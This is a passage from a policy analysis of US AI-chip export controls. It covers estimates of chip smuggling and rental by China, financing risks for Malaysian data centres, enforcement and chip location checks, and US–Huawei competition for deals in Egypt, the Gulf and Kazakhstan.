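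Shipping records show a much smaller trade. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit networks, found 50 shipments worth a total of $13.4 million that were diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, about half the price of a new eight-chip server. Large smugglers presumably take more care with their paperwork, so the small total is weak evidence against the larger estimates.

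Earlier estimates were lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 alone, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 through 2025. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its dealer calculation from CNAS, so the overlap is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

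### How much Chinese companies rent

Rental is even harder to measure, because cloud companies don't publish how much computing power Chinese customers use. King knows of no company that gives the figure to the US government either (*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, 2026).

*ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (García Herrero, 2026) cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented capacity abroad supplies about 23% of China's computing power in 2026, and reports that two-thirds of the overseas demand is in Southeast Asia. If the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were a third of China's total at the end of 2025, that total was about 2 million. Chinese companies would then rent about 460,000 abroad, including 300,000 in Southeast Asia. That is less than smuggling supplies, and about as much as China's legal purchases from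 foreign suppliers, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts at over 460,000. China's total has probably grown since 2025, so the amount rented may be higher.

García Herrero also estimates, from known owners and tenants, that 32% of working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China. If every unidentified tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63%. In Malaysia and Thailand, even the base estimate is above 45%. Teoh reports a similar industry view, that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts serves the Chinese market. Nvidia limits its cloud partners to 49% Chinese business.

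These shares include ordinary servers and the recommender systems that BIS exempts, so the November rule affects a smaller share of the market.

### Who financed the data centres

Chinese money for a data centre in Kenya came as a loan to the government, whereas in Malaysia it comes mostly as rent. García Herrero finds that 84% of data-centre capacity in the region is colocation, in which an owner builds the site and leases space and power to tenants. Banks lend for construction and expect to be repaid from the rent. Large American cloud companies more often build their own data centres and fund them from profits or by selling bonds.

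Syndicated loans, which several banks share, have raised $48 billion for these data centres since 2023. Southeast Asian banks provided 31%, or about $15 billion, European banks 19% and Chinese banks 12%. Southeast Asian and Chinese banks have lent at least $3.6 billion to projects that get more than 80% of their revenue from Chinese sources. The total is probably higher, because few borrowers disclose their tenants.

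Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion towards a loan to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly for data centres in the region. ByteDance can repay from its worldwide advertising income even if a site in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, stands empty. A Malaysian bank that lent to the site's owner can rely only on the rent for repayment.

García Herrero expects the data centres' owners to lose most. Bridge and DayOne, two operators tied to China mainly through ByteDance, hold 35% of the ten largest operators' combined capacity. Their tenants now need licences, and they can't use the exemption for American-owned companies. American private-equity firms own four of the ten and were considering selling all four, but buyers will now want to know who the tenants are.

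### A data centre with a Chinese tenant

Suppose a Malaysian company owns a site in Johor with 8,000 B300 chips, and a Chinese AI developer rents half of them on a five-year contract. The site cost about $770 million at the prices used for Kenya. Banks lent $540 million of that at 6%, repayable in equal yearly instalments over five years. Each chip rents for $4 an hour, 24 hours a day, and running costs are assumed to be the same for any tenant.

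| Millions of dollars a year | Tenant stays | Tenant leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | 280 | 140 |
| Running costs | 40 | 40 |
| Loan repayments and interest | 128 | 128 |
| **Left for the owner** | **112** | **−28** |

Each B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, so the tenant's 4,000 chips total 216 million, or 18 times the threshold. The owner has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and BIS will judge the application case by case. Without a licence, the owner could cut the tenant back to 222 chips, just under the threshold. It could also keep renting out all 4,000 and risk being refused new chips later. An owner that already has all the chips it needs for five years might be tempted to take that risk, but it would worry the owner's banks. If BIS has not decided by the deadline, the owner has to choose between these options without knowing whether it will get a licence.

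If the tenant left, the owner could still cover the loan by renting out about 800 of the 4,000 vacated chips at the old price, or 1,600 at half the price. But other operators would be looking for customers at the same time. If prices halved across the region and the remaining tenants renegotiated, the owner would be $28 million short even with every chip in use.

Lenders were already nervous before BIS issued the rule. Bankers told Teoh in mid-November that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled and might stay stalled for up to six months. These delays are better evidence than the African projects that uncertainty over licences deters investors, because Malaysia already has customers and electricity. The bankers were anonymous, though, and spoke in a week when the Megaspeed allegations dominated the news. Investors feared that YTL Power's data-centre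 business was exposed to Megaspeed, and the company lost an eighth of its market value that week.

*‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes a former project manager who thinks up to half of the region's signed future capacity "may not happen". Many of those projects were doubtful anyway, so attributing every cancellation to the rule would exaggerate its effect. Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum power demand of 23,500 megawatts, about 17 times the capacity Teoh reports, and the same manager says operators reserved electricity early to fix its price.

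Chip rental prices should give an earlier signal. If they fall in Johor but stay steady in the United States, Chinese tenants are probably leaving faster than others arrive. García Herrero also suggests watching Malaysia's server imports, cancelled leases, American licence approvals for Chinese tenants, and whether large American cloud companies take over the empty space. The US-China trade truce expires on 10 January, five weeks before the licence deadline, and a new deal could change the rule before its effects are visible.

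### How the five governments responded

Malaysia had begun to control chip exports well before the November rule. In March 2025 its trade minister said the US government wanted it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips that entered the country, according to Fortune (2025). Since July 2025 Malaysian law has required companies to get a permit before they send American AI chips out of the country. The requirement covers only hardware that leaves, so it doesn't affect a Chinese company that rents chips in Johor. It also doesn't stop smugglers who mislabel shipments to avoid applying for a permit.

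The government's position on Megaspeed hardened within days. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said there was no "credible evidence" or formal foreign request to justify investigating Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that by 19 November Malaysia was investigating the subsidiary and Johari was telling operators to follow the American rules. He also said that Malaysia had yet to receive evidence of illegal re-exports and could not "simply accuse". *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that customs officers will help check past shipments. After BIS listed the seven companies, Malaysia instructed data centres not to host or serve them.

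On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said he would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States, but not one that stopped Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own market (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). Both conditions concern factories. His ministers have told companies to comply with the BIS rule, which concerns the chips inside data centres.

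In a trade agreement with the United States signed on 26 October 2025, Malaysia promised to align itself with American export controls and keep its companies from undermining them. The agreement was to take effect only after both governments had completed their domestic procedures and notified each other. Its value to Malaysia became less certain in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that the agreement had reduced. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had still described the chip conditions as a matter for negotiation in December 2025, so the promise is a doubtful basis for expecting Malaysia to enforce American rules.

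Singapore has also been investigating Megaspeed, and complained on 12 November that it had "received limited information or assistance" from the United States. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) cites an American statement that officials from both countries inspected a Megaspeed site together in June 2025. Both accounts could be true if the Americans joined the visit but did not share their evidence. In a separate case, Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would receive the equipment. Prosecutors there can use local fraud law without enforcing an American export rule.

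There is little public evidence yet of how Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil will respond. Thailand has the most to lose of the three, because more than 45% of its data-centre capacity is linked to China and one of the seven listed companies is in the country. Indonesia has less Chinese-linked capacity but hosted the chips that INF Tech rented. For Brazil, the licence requirement may mainly delay orders by its own companies.

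### Enforcement and location checks

BIS opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and listed the company in November 2026. An AI chip is useful for perhaps five years, so a diverted chip could have been used for almost half its useful life between the start of the investigation and the listing. Nvidia had already put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list in June 2025.

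CNAS (2025) blames a lack of money. BIS's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms while the agency took on new controls against Russia and China. Congress has since raised the agency's total budget to about $235 million for fiscal 2026, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. The November rule adds more work, including licence applications from five more countries and checks on data-centre customers worldwide. Tan expects cloud companies to do most of the vetting, which will raise their costs, and warns that some may turn to Chinese chips as a result.

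Location checks could save some of this effort. Under the Chip Security Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in 2025, exporters would have to equip advanced chips with a way to verify where they are. One method times a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip returns a reply that only it could have signed, and the delay limits how far away it can be:

maximum distance = speed of light in fibre × delay ÷ 2

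Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server in Johor sends a chip a signal and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal travels both ways. It can't be in China, whose nearest point is almost twice as far. A slower reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because a busy network also causes delays. Checking chips in Laos would require closer servers. Vientiane is only about 350 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would have to get a reply within 3.5 milliseconds to rule out China.

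With such checks, Nvidia could have found out fairly quickly whether Megaspeed's 50,000 unlocated chips were still in Malaysia. But chips already sold may not support the checks, and some chips will not respond because they are broken or switched off. If 1% of the chips at the Johor site were broken or switched off, BIS would have 80 to account for there alone, which would still require a visit.

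Nvidia objects to any built-in mechanism that would let outsiders disable its chips, since a hacker might use it too. A location check doesn't need such a mechanism, but buyers may find it hard to verify that there isn't one. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia in 2025 about possible "backdoors" in its chips. A ministry in Laos or Kenya might have similar doubts about putting its tax records on hardware that reports to an American server, and Huawei could use those doubts to sell its own chips. Location checks also can't detect remote rental, since a chip in Johor would correctly report its location even if a Chinese company were renting it.

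## US chips as a bargaining offer: Egypt and the Gulf

In August 2026 Huawei was bidding to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, and the US State Department began asking American companies to make a rival offer. Egyptian buyers need a US licence for advanced chips, but refusing one would have made Huawei's sale easier. The US government preferred to offer Egypt American chips, and it could attach conditions to the licence.

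### How access becomes a bargain

Washington can offer a buyer an export licence, but the buyer also needs Nvidia or another company to accept the order and set chips aside, which Washington can encourage but usually can't dictate. American public lenders can help finance the purchase if the buyer is short of money. In return for its offer, Washington has asked for strict security at the data centre, reports on who uses it, the removal of Chinese suppliers, and investment in the United States.

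A government should not concede more for a licence than the licence is worth to it:

value of a licence = what the buyer can get with it − what it can get without it

If no other supplier can deliver, the buyer gets almost nothing without a US export licence, so Washington can ask for a lot in return. A credible offer from Huawei makes the licence less valuable to the buyer, whose government can then hold out for better terms even if it never buys a Huawei chip. Governments therefore have a reason to invite Huawei to bid. Malaysia received a call from the US Secretary of State and an offer of $50 million after reports that it was leaning towards Huawei.

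In countries that need no licence, such as Kenya and Angola, Washington can offer only finance or an American company's investment.

### Huawei's bid and the American response

Hawkins and colleagues at Bloomberg reported on 26 August 2026 that Huawei had responded to an Egyptian government tender. Huawei proposed 1,408 of its Ascend 950 chips for training models and another 600 chips, either 950s or the older 910B, for two clusters that would run finished models. It planned to build the infrastructure in 12 months.

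The data centres were for military, surveillance and other government uses. Huawei's partner was iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition and surveillance company that the United States put on the Entity List in 2019. Their software would identify people and vehicles using a national population database and give officials a view of a whole city on one screen. One page of the 102-page presentation showed the badge of China's Ministry of Public Security among its examples.

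Huawei's offer was small by the standards of American AI companies. At the speeds given earlier, the 1,408 training chips would do the work of about 210 of Nvidia's B300s. The other 600 chips, if Egypt got the newer model, would match about 300 B300s at running models. The whole order would equal roughly 500 B300s.

At the prices assumed earlier, Huawei's 2,008 chips would cost $40 million, enough to buy 1,000 B300s. For this order, a US licence would be worth the difference of about 500 B300s, or $20 million. Egypt could reasonably accept some American inspections in exchange for the licence, but $20 million would be too little to justify removing Huawei from the country's telephone networks, which could cost many times as much.

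The State Department approached Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about forming a consortium, hoping to have an offer to rival Huawei's ready before the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, arrived in Cairo the following week, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* (Stan, 2026). American AI companies had not seen Egypt as an important market, and the Trump administration had not made it a priority in its AI diplomacy. A State Department spokesperson told Bloomberg that Egypt was one of dozens of countries in talks with Washington about American AI.

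Hawkins and colleagues could not establish which uses the American offer would cover or whether Washington would restrict any of them. A licence could forbid surveillance or military use of the chips. But those seem to be among the main uses Egypt had in mind, so a strict licence might leave that part of the project to Huawei. Under a lenient licence, American companies would be supplying a surveillance system that Washington might have criticised if China had built it.

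It is also unclear whether American officials reminded Egypt that using Ascend chips could break US export rules. Threatening Egypt might have been awkward while the State Department was trying to win its business. Egypt is a long-standing security partner and receives about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid, which gives the United States more influence over it than over most countries that borrow from China. But cutting that aid would be an extreme response to an order for 2,008 chips.

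### Xi's visit and the Nvidia announcement

Xi arrived in Cairo on 1 September. He and President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi promised to cooperate more on AI and technology but signed no AI agreement. *Xi makes first Egypt visit in decade* (Al-Monitor, 2026) covers both the trip and the dispute over Huawei's bid.

Egypt's communications minister, Raafat Hendy, then met an American group that wanted to build a data centre and AI hub, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reported on 3 September. Heka Data's chairman, Ahmed El-Hefny, led the delegation, according to Telecompaper's *Egypt meets Heka Data and US consortium over integrated data centre*. Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft were not named as members, so this was probably not the consortium the State Department had been trying to form.

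On 8 September Vodafone Business, Cassava Technologies and Elsewedy Electric signed agreements for a data centre with Nvidia chips, and Hendy announced the project the next day. Lee presents this as a win for Washington after Xi's visit. The project does not appear to be the result of the tender that Huawei entered, although the order of events fits Lee's reading.

Huawei offered to build data centres for the government, while the three companies plan to own a site and sell computing power to businesses and public bodies. None of the three was among the companies that the State Department reportedly approached, although Nvidia will supply the technology. The signing came only 13 days after Bloomberg's report, which is very little time to design a $1 billion project and agree on its ownership, so the companies had probably been negotiating for months.

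Washington may still have influenced the timing or encouraged Nvidia to take part. The new site could host work that the government would otherwise have given to Huawei. Cassava Technologies' *Launch of Egypt’s First National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Factory* lists government entities among the intended users and includes a promise to keep data in Egypt. A ministry could therefore rent Nvidia chips to process its tax records while the army considered Huawei's offer for its own systems.

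| | Huawei's bid | Vodafone–Cassava–Elsewedy project |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the equipment | Probably the Egyptian government | A private joint venture |
| Chips | 2,008 Ascends | Nvidia chips, number not announced |
| Timetable | 12 months to build | 20 megawatts over three years, later 200 |
| Announced cost | None | $200 million at first, $1 billion in full |
| US licence for the chips | The US warns that using them may break its rules | Needed because Egypt is in Country Group D:4 |
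| Known status | No announced award | Agreements signed |

### What $1 billion would pay for

The $1 billion is the cost of the full 200 megawatts. Estado de Minas' *Egito pretende construir centro de dados de IA de US$ 1 bilhão* (2026), an AFP report, puts the budget for the first phase, of 20 megawatts, at $200 million. At the prices in the Kenyan example, filling 200 megawatts with AI servers would cost nearly $8 billion, so $1 billion looks adequate only for the 20-megawatt site, where the servers would cost nearly $800 million.

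A 20-megawatt building, with its cooling and generators, would cost about $170 million of the $200 million at Kenyan prices. The remaining $30 million would buy fewer than 400 B300s with their servers and network, about a tenth of the number that would fit in half the building. The same $200 million could pay for a smaller site with about 2,000 B300s. The partners may intend customers or later investors to pay for most of the chips, or they may plan to use much of the building for ordinary servers. The first phase could therefore have no more AI computing power than Huawei proposed.

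The money appears to come from the partners and other investors rather than the Egyptian budget. TechCentral's *Egypt's biggest data centre will have Vodacom money behind it* (2026) reports that Vodafone Egypt, a unit of the South African mobile operator Vodacom, will invest through a joint venture with the other two companies. It will own about 30%, according to *Vodacom eyes SA and Kenya for AI data centre hubs after Egypt* (McLeod, 2026). If shareholders paid the whole $1 billion in proportion to their stakes, Vodafone Egypt would owe about $300 million, or about $150 million if banks lent half.

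According to Tanner, in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy Electric form Africa Data Centers Egypt*, the ministry describes the $200 million as foreign direct investment that should grow to $1 billion. Elsewedy is Egyptian, so that sum might not include its contribution. The state also has an indirect interest, because it controls Telecom Egypt, which owns 45% of Vodafone Egypt. This gives Telecom Egypt an indirect 13.5% stake in the joint venture.

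Neither the companies nor BIS has announced a licence, but one could still exist, because US law generally keeps applications confidential. None of the three partners has a Chinese parent, so the headquarters test shouldn't be a problem. The partners could start on the building and the power supply before they had permission for the chips. According to Williams, however, no construction milestones or customer contracts had been publicly reported as of 7 November. Cassava had promised to provide Nvidia-based computing power in South Africa by June 2025 but began installing it only in March 2026, even though it didn't need a licence for that country.

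The first phase, if built in full, would add 20 megawatts, or 5.6%, to the 360 megawatts of active data-centre capacity that the Africa Data Centres Association counts on the continent. The full project would increase that capacity by more than half.

### Huawei's bid and Chinese investment

Egypt has not publicly awarded the contract or rejected Huawei's bid. The government may still be evaluating the bid, may have dropped the tender, or may be using the bid to get a better American offer. It would probably struggle to hide an award to Huawei for long, because the deal would be the company's first confirmed export of Ascend chips, but it could more easily conceal a decision not to proceed.

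The Egyptian government has good reasons not to offend China. Nedopil counts $12.2 billion of Chinese investment in Egypt announced in the first half of 2026. That is 61 times the first-phase budget of the Nvidia project and 12 times its full budget. Companies don't always carry out announced plans, and much of the money is probably for factories and energy rather than computing. But an Egyptian minister choosing a chip supplier could have far more at stake in China's industrial investment than in the data centre itself.

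Egypt's debt to China is a weaker explanation. Chinese lenders hold only about 5% of its public external debt, a much smaller share than in Laos or Djibouti. If Chinese money affects the choice, the investment Egypt hopes to attract is a more likely influence than old loans. There is no evidence that China has made any of that investment conditional on the Huawei contract.

American companies and their partners have continued to make proposals. *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 24 September that the communications ministry was preparing a memorandum with Nvidia. In November the American company Aedan Looking Glass and the Saudi-backed developer Magnom Properties announced a $750 million AI data centre in Egypt's new administrative capital (XOL Africa, *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt’s New Capital*,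 2026). Like the Vodafone project, the data centre will need a licence if it uses advanced American chips.

Egypt wants to build five to seven very large data centres within four to five years and to export services from some of them by 2030 (Whitehead, 2026, *Egypt Plans Up to Seven ‘Mega Data Centres’, Targets Exports by 2030*). Using Nvidia chips in one of them wouldn't exclude Huawei from the rest.

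### Gulf states pay with investment

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia can pay for their chips without Chinese or American loans, so Washington has asked them for different things, mainly money for American projects and fewer ties to Chinese suppliers.

G42, the Emirati AI company that planned the stalled Kenyan site with Microsoft, once bought equipment from Huawei and invested in Chinese technology companies. Its chief executive said in December 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the US and China. Its investment fund then sold its Chinese holdings. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a security agreement that the US and Emirati governments helped negotiate.

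This was a large concession, but G42 did not immediately get unrestricted access to chips. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw five gigawatts of power. The Emirates promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that Washington had approved some Nvidia exports only after the Emirates made concrete plans for matching investment.

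In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to buy American chips. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s if it met security and reporting requirements. At the 4-bit speed used to calculate TPP, 35,000 GB300s total 2.1 billion TPP, more than two and a half times the three-year quota that the AI Diffusion Rule would have set for the whole of either the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

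At Kenyan prices, each company would need about $3.4 billion to buy and house the chips. The Emirates had already announced a plan to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and Saudi Arabia had promised $600 billion, which it later raised to nearly $1 trillion. Such totals usually include investments that would have happened anyway, but Egypt still could not match even a small fraction of them. Under the formula for value, a licence is also worth less to a poor country. A Gulf government with a licence can fill a huge data centre, while a country that can afford only 500 chips gains less and so has less reason to make a large concession.

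Adeli (2026), in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*, says that when the Emirates left the D:4 list in July 2026, the Commerce Department also moved the country into Group A:5, which contains close US allies. Leaving D:4 matters more for AI chips. Joining A:5 would make some other controlled goods easier to buy, but Adeli's essay is not enough to establish that the move happened.

The break with Chinese suppliers mostly concerned G42 and its computing hardware. Other Emirati and Saudi bodies have continued to work with Chinese companies on applications. Lee's examples include Baidu's cloud and self-driving research, Alibaba's smart-city projects and an agreement with Huawei on Arabic-language AI. The Gulf governments can therefore buy American chips for their largest data centres and Chinese technology for other purposes. Washington seems willing to tolerate this if the chips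 are secure.

The Gulf approvals work well for winning concessions. They are less clearly useful for denying computing power to China, because each large data centre abroad is another one that Chinese companies might rent from or smugglers might target. Reporting requirements reduce that risk if someone checks the reports.

### Nvidia chips in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan is the best documented Central Asian case. Chinese lenders have financed many of its oil, gas and pipeline projects, but it owes China a smaller share of its government debt than Kyrgyzstan or Tajikistan does. In July 2025, Kazakhstan opened a supercomputer in Astana that uses Nvidia H200 chips. It built the machine with Presight, an Emirati company controlled by G42.

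Kazakhstan is in Country Group D:1 and the H200 is above the speed threshold, so the sale needed a US licence. The government says the machine performs about two quintillion 8-bit operations a second. That implies about 500 chips if the figure uses Nvidia's advertised speed with sparsity, or 1,000 without it. The number of chips is therefore of the same order of magnitude as in Huawei's Egyptian bid, but each chip is considerably faster at arithmetic than an Ascend 950.

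In November 2025, Kazakhstan announced a $2 billion plan to buy more Nvidia technology while President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev was visiting Washington. At Kenyan prices, $2 billion could pay for about 21,000 B300s and the buildings to house them, and the site would need around 51 megawatts. The two countries also agreed that an American company would help develop Kazakhstan's tungsten deposits. Tungsten is important for weapons and machine tools, and China dominates its production. The agreements may have been separate, but Kazakhstan can offer Washington minerals, which Djibouti cannot.

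The supercomputer shows that a country can get Nvidia chips even if it borrows from China and needs a licence. The larger plan is weaker evidence, because a signed agreement can take years to become a working data centre, as Kenya's experience shows.

### American public finance

President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program in July 2025. Under the programme, groups of companies can propose complete AI packages for foreign buyers, and the government can help the groups it chooses with diplomacy, export licences and finance. The order gave the programme no lending budget of its own, so the money has to come from existing agencies.

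The two main US financing agencies are the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), which invests in developing countries, and the Export-Import Bank of the United States (US Exim), which helps foreign customers buy American goods. Their financing limits apply to all industries and countries combined, and neither agency has reserved its full capacity for AI.

| | DFC | US Exim | China Eximbank concessional loan |
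|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on total lending and commitments | $205 billion, raised from $60 billion in December 2025 | $135 billion | No comparable public limit |
| Typical borrower | A private company | A private company or government | A government |
| Share of the cost | Varies by project | Up to 85% of the export contract | Up to the whole contract |
| Length | Up to about 25 years | Depends on the equipment and project | Typically 20 years |
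| Interest | Usually near market rates | At or above internationally agreed minimums | Typically 2% |
| Supplier | No general rule that the goods be American | American exports, with content rules | A Chinese contractor |

The DFC lends mainly to private projects, so it suits Cassava better than it suits a Kenyan ministry that wants a second Konza. In 2021 it announced up to $300 million in loans for Cassava's African data centres, and in 2024 it joined Google and Finnfund, a Finnish development investor, in investing $90 million in the company. The US government was therefore backing the company that will run the Egyptian site well before the dispute over Huawei's bid.

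US Exim can lend to governments, and in 2019 Congress told it to use part of its capacity to compete with China in fields including AI. But the bank needs a reasonable assurance of repayment, which is hard to give if the borrower has recently defaulted, as Zambia did in 2020. The bank's content rules can also make AI servers harder to finance, because most of Nvidia's chips and many of the servers are made outside the United States.

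There is little public evidence that the new programme has financed a completed AI data centre in a country that borrows heavily from China. The $50 million offer to Malaysia is specific, but Malaysia is relatively rich. At Kenyan prices, that sum would pay for about 520 B300s and the building to house them, slightly more than the equivalent of Huawei's bid in Egypt. Washington could afford to match small Huawei projects in many countries if it decided to. Matching the Gulf data centres with public money would be far more expensive, and the Gulf governments don't need the money.

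### An American and a Chinese offer for the same work

Suppose Egypt could finance Huawei's chips with a Chinese loan at 2% and an equivalent Nvidia order with a US Exim loan at 5.5%. Both loans run for ten years with equal yearly payments, and US Exim covers 85% of the price. The table's last row discounts the payments at 9% a year, roughly what a borrower like Kenya pays on dollar bonds. The table is only an illustration, because it is unclear whether a Chinese bank would finance the Egyptian project.

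| Cost of the chips | Huawei, Chinese loan | Nvidia, US Exim loan |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2,008 Ascends | About 500 B300s |
| Price | $40 million | $20 million |
| Payment at the start | None | $3 million |
| Yearly payment | $4.5 million | $2.3 million |
| **Cost in today's money** | **$29 million** | **$18 million** |

The American offer costs less, despite its more expensive loan, because Nvidia's chips do much more computation per dollar. But if Egypt only wants to run models that are already trained, Huawei's offer is about 18% cheaper. For that work, 2,008 Ascends match about 1,000 B300s, which also cost $40 million, and the American offer would cost $35 million in today's money.

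Both calculations leave out software, which favours Nvidia, and electricity, which probably does too. They also assume that the chips last as long as the loan. If Egypt had to replace them after five years, it would still be repaying the old ones. A 20-year Chinese loan would increase Huawei's financial advantage but make that problem worse.

Adeli expects Huawei's offer to be faster than any American alternative and probably cheaper, though he gives no price. Huawei's plan takes 12 months and the Nvidia project three years, but the timetables are not directly comparable because Huawei's system is fairly small and the Nvidia project covers 20 megawatts. An American supplier could probably deliver 500 chips quickly once BIS had approved them.

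The conditions attached to each offer are harder to value. A Chinese loan would leave the repayment risk with the state, but Huawei appears ready to supply surveillance software without asking how the police will use it. An American licence may restrict how the chips are used and require inspections for years. A private American-backed data centre leaves the government with no loan to repay, but its owners need paying customers. Ministries might disagree about which offer to accept, with finance preferring the American conditions and interior the Chinese ones.

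### Why governments buy from both sides

Egypt's stated reasons for wanting AI data centres are mostly economic. Its 2025 AI strategy aims to raise the communications and technology sector to 7.7% of GDP by 2030 and support more than 250 AI companies, according to Adeli. Submarine cables between Europe and Asia cross Egypt, so data centres there can reach many foreign customers quickly. The ministry also wants government data to stay in the country. None of these aims requires a particular country's chips.

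*Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory* (Whitehead, 2026) describes Cairo as seeking several infrastructure partners at once. This lets the government compare prices and gives it more than one chance at a successful project. It also protects Egypt if the United States refuses to supply chips, China runs short of them, or Egypt falls out with either country. Malaysia's plan for one American and one Chinese system follows the same reasoning.

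If a country uses both Nvidia and Huawei chips, its engineers have to learn both CUDA and Huawei's CANN, and its developers have to test software twice. Two small clusters also can't train a model together as efficiently as one large cluster, so a country that splits a $40 million budget may end up with two systems that are good only for running models. Buying both makes more sense for countries such as Malaysia, which have enough work for two systems, than for Djibouti.

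Buying from both sides may also conflict with American conditions. Security rules could bar Huawei engineers from a data centre with licensed Nvidia chips, and Washington could grant a licence only if no part of the government used Huawei's Ascend chips. G42 accepted a similar choice because it wanted tens of thousands of chips. Egypt would gain much less from a single licence and might lose more, since it has $12.2 billion of announced Chinese investment.

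The competition gives smaller countries an advantage only while both suppliers want their business. Huawei can't offer 2,000 chips to every country without disappointing customers in China, and Washington may lose interest once it believes Huawei has no chips to spare. A government that invites a Huawei bid only to attract American attention also risks the State Department recognizing the tactic and declining to make a competing offer.

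### Frequent rule changes and American reliability

The strongest commercial objection to the American offer is that its terms keep changing. The rules for Egypt, Brazil and the Emirates have all changed since October 2023. A finance minister planning a data centre that will run for 20 years has little reason to assume the 2026 rules will still apply in 2030.

Adeli describes the change from the AI Diffusion Rule to individual deals as a move from exclusion by default to "negotiated inclusion". For a country with something to offer, negotiation can be better than a fixed tier, but another negotiation can undo the deal. BIS licences are usually valid for four years, so a government that wants to replace its chips after five will probably have to apply again.

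The US promise is also easier to reverse than the other government's. A government that removes its Huawei equipment can't recover the money if Washington later refuses a licence. It can reduce this risk by making concessions in stages, such as replacing some equipment after each delivery of chips. The Emirati arrangement roughly matches investment in the United States to data centres in the UAE, which at least gives both governments something to withhold.

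American officials can answer that Huawei is not a reliable supplier either. It depends on scarce memory, has disappointed buyers abroad and may soon need Chinese permission to install some systems. Nvidia chips that are already installed would keep working if BIS refused later orders, although repairs and replacement parts might become harder to get. If a cluster only has to last five years, receiving the first delivery matters more than what export rules apply in 2035.

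That defence is weaker for a large data centre, whose building and power lines should outlast several generations of chips. Washington could make its offer more attractive to the owner by committing in the original licence to rules for judging orders of replacement chips, but it would then have less power to demand new concessions later.
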